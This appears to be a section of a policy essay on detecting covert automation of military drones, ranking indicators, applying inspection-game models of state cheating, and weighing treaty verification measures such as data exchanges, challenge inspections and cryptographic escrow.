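The five families of indicators fail in different ways. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). "Behaviour in use" includes what examiners find in captured drones. The ranks are judgements based on the evidence for each family, not measured error rates.

| Family | Fewest false alarms | Fewest misses | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | 1 | 5 | 5 |
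| Tests | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Purchases | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Factories and stocks | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Behaviour in use causes the fewest false alarms because a captured drone with target-searching software and no way to receive orders has few innocent explanations. Tests come next, since a state may also hold autonomous trials as part of openly declared research. Purchases rank below tests because automated navigation can explain most orders for processors. Operator shortfalls rank lower still because they have more innocent causes, such as failed recruitment, late training and weapons for fixed targets. Factories and stocks cause the most false alarms, since any state that expects a long war or hopes to export drones will build up both.

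The indicators rank in nearly the opposite order for misses. A covertly automated force has to be large to matter in a major war, so production or stocks will almost always grow. Each autonomous drone also needs a processor and a sensor, which the state has to buy even if it disguises the purchases. A state can avoid an operator shortfall by training more people, although some won't go to the trouble. Tests are easier to hide, because engineers can use a few drones at a time or leave a control link transmitting. Observers can learn nothing from behaviour in use if a state saves its autonomous mode for the first day of a war, so this indicator also gives the least warning.

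Tests can give the longest warning because engineers will probably want working software before the state orders parts for a million drones. The parts arrive next, followed by the finished drones and then the stockpile. An operator shortfall gives less warning than any of these because, until most of the drones exist, the state can plausibly say that it will train the operators later.

Purchases rank above people in every column, which suggests that an analyst with limited time should look for processors and receivers before counting pilots. The least certain rank is the one for purchases in the misses column, because a state that buys ordinary electronics through civilian dealers might leave so little trace that its operators would be easier to count.

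### Deception in both directions

A state that knows foreigners count its operators can train more than it needs. If half of the covert states that would have shown a shortfall do this, the share of covert states that still show one drops from 60% to 30%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and a shortfall raises the probability of secret automation from 5% to only about 7%. If the share drops to 10%, the ratio is 0.5, and a shortfall would be mild evidence of honesty because covert states would take more care to avoid one than honest states do.

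A state may instead exaggerate how autonomous its weapons are, to seem stronger than it is. It can film one soldier in front of 200 drones and keep the other pilots out of the picture, or claim that the drones need no radio signal. If such bluffs raised the share of honest states with an apparent shortfall from 20% to 40%, they too would cut the ratio to 1.5. A state could also combine both kinds of deception, bluffing about today's drones while its engineers secretly work on making the claim true.

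Bluffing also makes a refusal to admit inspectors harder to interpret. Harack and colleagues point out that inspections might accidentally reveal that a state has exaggerated its power. They also cite research on Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN inspectors for fear they would expose information about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against his regime. If 90% of covert states and 60% of honest ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

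### Inspection games

A state that knows it is being tested can change its behaviour to pass, which ordinary statistics doesn't account for. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore extends the theory of statistical tests with game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what an opponent will do. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the first such models date from the early 1960s, when American researchers wanted to know how the superpowers could monitor arms control agreements. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that makes the state prefer to obey.

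A very small game shows how this can work. Suppose a state gains 10 points if it cheats without being caught, loses 30 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it is honest. If inspectors come with probability p and always recognise cheating, a cheater can expect

10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p

The state's expected payoff from cheating is zero when p is 25%, so it would lose on average by cheating if inspections were more frequent. In general, p has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. The inspections must also be unpredictable, or the state will cheat between them. The best strategy is usually to inspect at random, because inspecting every time wastes effort on a state that would never dare to cheat, and never inspecting invites cheating.

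The model in von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, adds the complication that inspectors can afford only a limited number of visits and the state can count them. When one visit remains for the next n months, and the penalty is b times the reward for cheating, his formula for the chance that the inspector should come this month simplifies to

1 ÷ (n + b)

With twelve months left and a penalty equal to the reward, the chance of a visit that month is 1 in 13. If the inspector doesn't come, the chance rises to 1 in 12 the next month, and so on until the last month, when the inspector is certain to come if the visit is still unused.

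Even this optimal schedule protects poorly. A state that wants to cheat once can expect to gain 11/13 of the reward, or about 85%. If the penalty is ten times the reward, the state can still expect to gain half the reward, because it can cheat safely once the inspector has left. In a version of von Stengel's model where the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, the state obeys for as long as inspections remain. An inspection scheme should therefore never let a state know that it has had its last visit.

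Operator counts are weaker than the inspections in these games because they make mistakes. Some models, described in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), include a probability of false alarm and a probability of missing a violation. In the small game, if a count exposes only 60% of cheaters, outsiders have to count operators 42% of the time instead of 25% to deter cheating (0.25 ÷ 0.6). If they also wrongly accuse 20% of honest states and punish them just as hard, honesty becomes less attractive:

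- an honest state expects −30 × 0.2 × p = −6p
- a cheating state expects 10 − 40 × 0.6 × p = 10 − 24p

Honesty is now better only if p is above 56%. False alarms will become more common as automated flight spreads. If half of honest forces showed a shortfall, then even if outsiders counted every time, an honest state would expect to lose 15 points and a cheating state only 14, so no amount of counting would deter cheating.

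An indicator the cheater knows about can still deter cheating if faking it is expensive enough. In last-minute conversion, the state pays for operators it doesn't expect to need, but an honest force of the same declared size would have to pay for them too, so the disguise adds little expense. It mainly cancels the savings in people from automation. A known operator count may therefore deter a state that wants covert automation because it is short of people, such as a small country planning a fleet much larger than its population could staff. It will have little effect on a state that wants automation for faster attacks, resistance to jamming or surprise.

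Processors keep more of their value as an indicator, because a state that leaves them out to avoid suspicion also gives up the autonomy. It can add them later, but installing them in a million drones takes time and many workers, and that work can also be detected.

Analysts might instead keep their indicators secret. This would help detection, because a state would not know what to fake, but it would weaken deterrence, because the state would not know what could expose it. As a compromise, inspectors could announce that they will check operators, receivers or processors at a randomly chosen base, without saying which of the three. The state would then have to prepare a convincing disguise for all three at every base.

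### What an agreement could add

Without an agreement, outsiders have to guess how many vehicles a state plans to use at once and how many each operator handles. Altmann proposes that states exchange information about their remotely operated weapons, as they did for major weapons under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). That treaty, signed in 1990 and now defunct, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. States also exchange data under the Vienna Document, which Altmann described in 2024 as still valid. Under these rules, agreed in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, they provide photographs of each type of weapon and, for tanks, the gun calibre and unladen weight. Altmann would add the size of uncrewed weapons to this data.

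Altmann's proposal covers weapons but not the people who control them. Checking for an operator shortfall would also require states to declare how many vehicles of each type they can use at once, how many control stations and qualified operators they have, and how many vehicles each operator handles. The last figure would probably help most, because without it a state could explain almost any shortfall by claiming afterwards that each operator handles more vehicles.

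Suppose these declarations explain most innocent shortfalls, so that only 5% of honest states still show an unexplained one. If covert states don't adapt, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 12, and a shortfall raises the probability that a state is covert from 5% to about 39%. If half of the covert states that would have shown a shortfall submit figures that add up, the ratio is 6, still twice what it was without an agreement, and the probability is 24%.

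Inspectors could also test whether the declared operators can do the job. If they choose 30 people at random from a list of 3,000 and a tenth of the list can't fly, the chance that at least one of the 30 will fail is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). Such tests would force a cheating state to train real operators instead of padding the list, but they can't show whether the state intends to use those operators.

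Altmann also wants states to accept observers at exercises and inspectors at bases. Observers at a rehearsed mass attack might not know whether the operators really approved each strike. But if operators spent only a few seconds on each target, the observers could ask the state how operators can identify targets that quickly.

The old European rules would need changes. The 2011 Vienna Document requires states to invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. An exercise with 1,000 drones and a few hundred people would fall far below those thresholds, so a new rule would have to count vehicles. The document also lets a state refuse further inspections after three in a calendar year. This creates the weakness in von Stengel's model, since a state that has had its third inspection in August knows it can refuse any more until January.

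Challenge inspections could help with this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests modelling them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice when a state suspects a violation. However, no state requested such an inspection in that treaty's first 25 years, which is a discouraging precedent. Altmann would like inspections to be done by an international organisation similar to the one for chemical weapons. He thinks mutual inspections, as under the Vienna Document, would suit a worldwide treaty less well.

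States have few successful models to copy. Outside nuclear weapons, Baker counts only two major arms control agreements since the Second World War that required verification, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the abandoned CFE treaty. States might find it easier to begin with voluntary data exchanges. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) note that such measures can start small, are easier to change than treaties and may later grow into formal rules. Voluntary measures can also attract governments that don't want to stake their full credibility on a treaty. But a government that joins voluntarily can stop sending data when it starts to cheat, and it doesn't need to explain why unless it has promised to continue.

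### Monitoring factories and robots

Inspectors could also follow the drones from the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that inspectors monitor military production facilities to make sure that a state isn't developing exceptionally powerful weapons, such as new weapons of mass destruction. They rate the feasibility of this "High" and estimate that it would take two to four years to design and put in place. They also propose that countries monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, using confidential financial data and occasional inspections. They rate the feasibility of this "High" too and estimate that it would take one to two years.

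A "High" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also expect political resistance and the loss of privacy to make military inspections hard to introduce.

Neither proposal is about covert automation. Monitoring robots is meant to give early warning of economic automation, which would be widespread and therefore easier to follow than a secret robotics programme. Inspectors at a drone factory would learn how many drones it makes, which would at least prevent the large overestimates of production that make it look as if there are too few operators. The nuclear treaty START I is a precedent for this kind of continuous monitoring at particular sites. But Ukraine alone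 has more than 160 drone manufacturers, so inspectors would need to monitor many sites.

Inspectors allowed to open the drones could learn more. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could show that a drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy, or reveal enough of the hardware to show that the onboard AI has no access to the firing mechanism. A computer elsewhere could still send the command to fire, but the drone would have to stay in contact with it, which would limit the drone's range and make it vulnerable to jamming. For drones with enough computing power and access to their own weapons, the state would have to prove which software is installed, and the methods for that are still speculative. One would lock each drone to a single AI model, which the army could then no longer update.

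Overall, Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make rules for data centres verifiable. The difference is partly political, since armies guard their weapons more closely than companies guard most of their computers.

### The secrecy objection

Every measure that helps inspectors may also help an enemy. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. An adversary could also use data about where operators work to target them. Russia and Ukraine deliberately hunt each other's drone crews.

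States could reveal less by exchanging totals for each type of vehicle without the locations, but inspectors would then not know where to check the totals. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called cryptographic escrow to solve this. The state hands over an encrypted list of its bases and operators, then unlocks only the entries that the inspectors select. It can't change the list afterwards, and the inspectors never see the other entries. This protects most of the locations, although a state could still leave a secret base off the list.

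States could also delay the exchange until the data is less sensitive. This is useful for records of past attacks but much less useful for early warning. A state can train new operators within three months, so a year-old count might be a poor measure of its current force.

Inspectors can sometimes measure one property of a weapon without learning anything else about its design. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI systems have no equivalent physical measurement. For drones, the nearest equivalent would be a device that detects whether a radio receiver or a powerful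 processor is present without revealing the rest of the design. It would detect some drones whose hardware contradicts their declared role, but not a software change in a drone that is allowed to have both parts.

Harack and colleagues observe that an inspection gives away no secrets if foreign intelligence agencies already know everything it could reveal. Satellite images and leaked contracts have already exposed much about the Alabuga factory, so inspectors who counted drones at its gates would probably learn little that Russia still keeps secret.

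These replies work best for states that want to protect locations and designs. They do not help a state that wants to hide its totals, for instance because it has claimed to have far more drones or operators than it does. Such a state would have to refuse the exchange or lie in it, even if a person orders every attack.
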